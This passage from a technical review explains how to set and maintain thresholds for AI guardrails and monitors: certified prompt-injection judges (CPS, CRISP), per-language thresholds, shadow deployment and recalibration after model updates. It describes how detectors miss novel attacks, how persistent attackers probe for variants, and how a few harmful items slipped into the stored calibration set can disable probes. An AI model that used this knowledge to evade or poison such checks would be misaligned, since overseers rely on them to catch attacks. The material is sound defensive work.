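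Instructions, unlike thresholds, have no natural testing order, so the team's simpler method, CPS, corrects for the number of candidates. It writes 20 sets of instructions using only training data and tests each on separate data. It divides the 10% chance of error among the 20 tests, or 0.5% each. CPS then chooses the passing candidate that allows the most safe items, or returns nothing if none passes.

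Few candidate instructions can pass when the test set is small. The Deepset dataset provided 149 attacks for these tests, so to show a miss rate below 10%, a candidate could miss at most five (3.4%). CPS found no instructions that passed on Deepset for either of the two judges.

CRISP, the team's second method, uses the test results to write better candidates. In each of 20 rounds, a language model can rewrite two sets of instructions. It changes the best certified set to allow more safe items, and the most promising uncertified set to catch more attacks. The risk is that repeated rewriting will fit the instructions to the test data, which would invalidate the guarantee. CRISP prevents this by taking its examples from the training data and restricting what the search learns from the held-out attacks:

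1. It calculates an upper bound on the miss rate from the training data, and rejects the candidate if the bound exceeds the limit.
2. Otherwise, it calculates the same kind of bound from the held-out attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, the search learns only that the candidate passed this check.
3. If not, the search receives a rounded estimate from the held-out attacks, which uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the search stops.

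The table shows the test results with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. BIPIA contains documents with and without hidden instructions, and Deepset contains users' prompts.

| Guardrail | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: safe items blocked | Deepset: attacks missed | Deepset: safe items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, original instructions | 38% | 7% | 35% | 3% |
| CRISP, limit of 10% | 1% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
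| CRISP, limit of 20% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| CRISP, limit of 30% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| PIGuard, a guard classifier | 15% | 14% | 8% | 0% |

For prompt injection, CRISP found certified instructions in all 12 combinations of judge, dataset and limit, while CPS found them in only eight. Every certified judge stayed within its limit on the test data. To check that this wasn't luck, Jawad and colleagues ran CRISP on 50 different splits of BIPIA, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. With the miss rate limited to 20%, CRISP found certified instructions in 49 of the splits and always stayed within the limit. But the miss rate averaged only 9%, so the method was stricter than it had to be and probably blocked more safe items than necessary.

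The guarantee covers misses but not false alarms. On BIPIA, the certified GPT-5.4 mini judges blocked 11% to 22% of safe documents, far more than the 1% that *Gate AI* allows. A judge like this may be more useful for selecting items for a further check than for blocking them.

The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who keep trying. In a test with 30 attacks and up to 100 variants of each, a CRISP judge with a limit of 10% let through at most 7%, or two of the 30. Judges produced by two ordinary prompt optimisers let through about 80%. But this CRISP judge, which used GPT-4o mini, also blocked 42% of safe documents in the main test, and that tendency to block may explain much of its resistance.

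### Thresholds for categories, languages and sources

An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 450 of 900,000 safe English messages and 550 of 100,000 safe Spanish ones. The overall rate is 0.1%, but the rate is 0.05% for English and 0.55% for Spanish. To find such differences, *Gate AI* calculates the threshold each data source would need to meet the target false positive rate. If these thresholds vary widely, no single threshold suits every source.

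Each threshold needs its own evidence. To show a false positive rate below 0.1% in each of ten languages, the operator needs at least 3,000 safe items per language, or 30,000 in total. For a small group, the operator may have to accept a looser limit or send more items to review. When a severity score has no labelled data, the operator can start from the rubric, as Ding and colleagues did.

The operator also has to decide whether groups should have the same probability threshold or the same false positive rate, since they generally can't have both. The cost rule gives the same threshold to every group with the same costs. But if a larger share of Spanish messages than English ones is unsafe, the safe Spanish messages may also score higher on average, and more of them would then exceed the threshold. Setting equal false positive rates would protect Spanish speakers from these extra mistaken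 blocks, but the guardrail would allow some Spanish messages that it would block in English at the same probability.

New kinds of attack can defeat any of these thresholds. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three prompt-injection detectors at a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary prompts, then applied them to other kinds of attack. Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. The missed attacks had average scores of at most 0.01, so using a somewhat lower threshold or sending borderline scores to a reviewer would have caught few of them.

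The usual calibration error can hide this problem when a test set contains few attacks, just as it can hide errors in rare high scores. In a test of one kind of attack, one detector's expected calibration error was 6% overall, but 91% when Biswas calculated it for attacks alone.

### Scoring live traffic before blocking it

A shadow deployment, like the one Anthropic used to measure its final system's refusals, lets the operator count the flags, label a sample of them and correct the threshold before any user is affected. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent in production. On the monitor's first day in shadow mode, a rule against repeated boilerplate wrongly flagged star ratings that about ten content sources all used, and it would have done so every day. The developer corrected the rule the same day, and the monitor flagged nothing over the following 26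 days.

The 26 days without a false alarm are weaker evidence than the early catch. If the days are independent, they support only a false-alarm rate below about 11% of days. They are also not evidence of the monitor's ability to detect real failures, for which the paper relies on six offline test cases.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a similar practice at a gateway that controls a company's use of language models. Administrators try new usage limits on real traffic, without blocking anything, until they understand the effect. They can also test a draft rule on recent usage before switching it on. The gateway records every policy change and shows which version it has saved and which it is enforcing. For a guardrail with a risk score, similar records would let the operator trace a jump in flags to a particular threshold change.

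Shadow deployment can't show how people will react to being blocked. Some users will rephrase harmless requests that were blocked, and attackers will start looking for versions that pass. The first weeks of real blocking should therefore be measured separately.

### Upkeep

Once the guardrail is blocking items, the operator can monitor the flag rate and the distribution of scores without any labels. If a service normally flags 1,090 of a million exchanges a day, the daily count would vary randomly by about 33 either way if flags were independent. The actual variation is larger because one user can cause many flags, but a jump of several hundred is worth investigating. To find the cause, the operator can rescore a fixed set of stored safe items. If their scores have changed, the scorer or the guarded model has changed; otherwise, the traffic has probably changed.

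Stable flag rates don't show that the guardrail is still catching unsafe items. To check that, someone has to label items that scored below the threshold. A random sample of these will probably include none of the few unsafe ones, so it is more efficient to label more items near the threshold. If six of the ten unsafe exchanges missed in the earlier example were among the 5,000 that scored just below the threshold, labelling those 5,000 would find all six.

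The operator still has to sample exchanges with very low scores, where the misses in Biswas's tests occurred. Finding nothing unsafe in a random sample of 3,000 is evidence that the unsafe rate is below 0.1%, but there could still be almost 1,000 unsafe exchanges. Random sampling can therefore reveal a large failure, but regular tests with known and new attacks are needed to find smaller ones.

Some changes require a new threshold even if the traffic stays the same:

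| What changes | What the operator has to redo |
|---|---|
| The scorer or a judge's instructions | Rescore the stored items and reset the threshold |
| The guarded model, if a probe reads its activations | Recompute the activations, rescore and reset |
| The policy | Relabel the stored items, then reset |
| The users, languages or product | Collect and label new items, then reset |

In *ConformalGuard*'s procedure for changing the scorer, the operator freezes the new version, scores a fresh set of legitimate items with it, calculates new thresholds from those scores, and only then deploys it.

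*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measures what happens if an operator keeps the old threshold after the guarded model changes. The researchers trained probes on one version of a model, set each threshold to flag 1% of safe prompts, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the next version. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by at least half in one.

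In the worst case, when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced its base version, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the test where the false positive rate fell, one instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced another, and the probe's recall dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 tests, so an operator who checked only the AUC would have noticed neither problem.

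Eight of the ten increases were in the first nine tests, most of which compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version. The other nine tests mostly covered updates to models that were already instruction-tuned, which are closer to the updates a deployed service gets. Only three of those nine tests showed a large change. The two groups also differed in how the model received the prompts, so the type of update may not explain all of the difference.

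When the researchers reset the threshold using 1,000 stored safe prompts, the average false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine of the first tests. The reset required no new labels, but it doesn't always restore recall. In the worst case, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

The stored prompts must not include harmful ones. A 1% threshold based on 1,000 prompts depends on the ten or so with the highest scores, so a few harmful prompts in the set can push it far too high. When the set contained ten high-scoring harmful prompts, the probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. An operator should therefore restrict who can change the stored set, and test the new threshold on labelled harmful prompts before using it.
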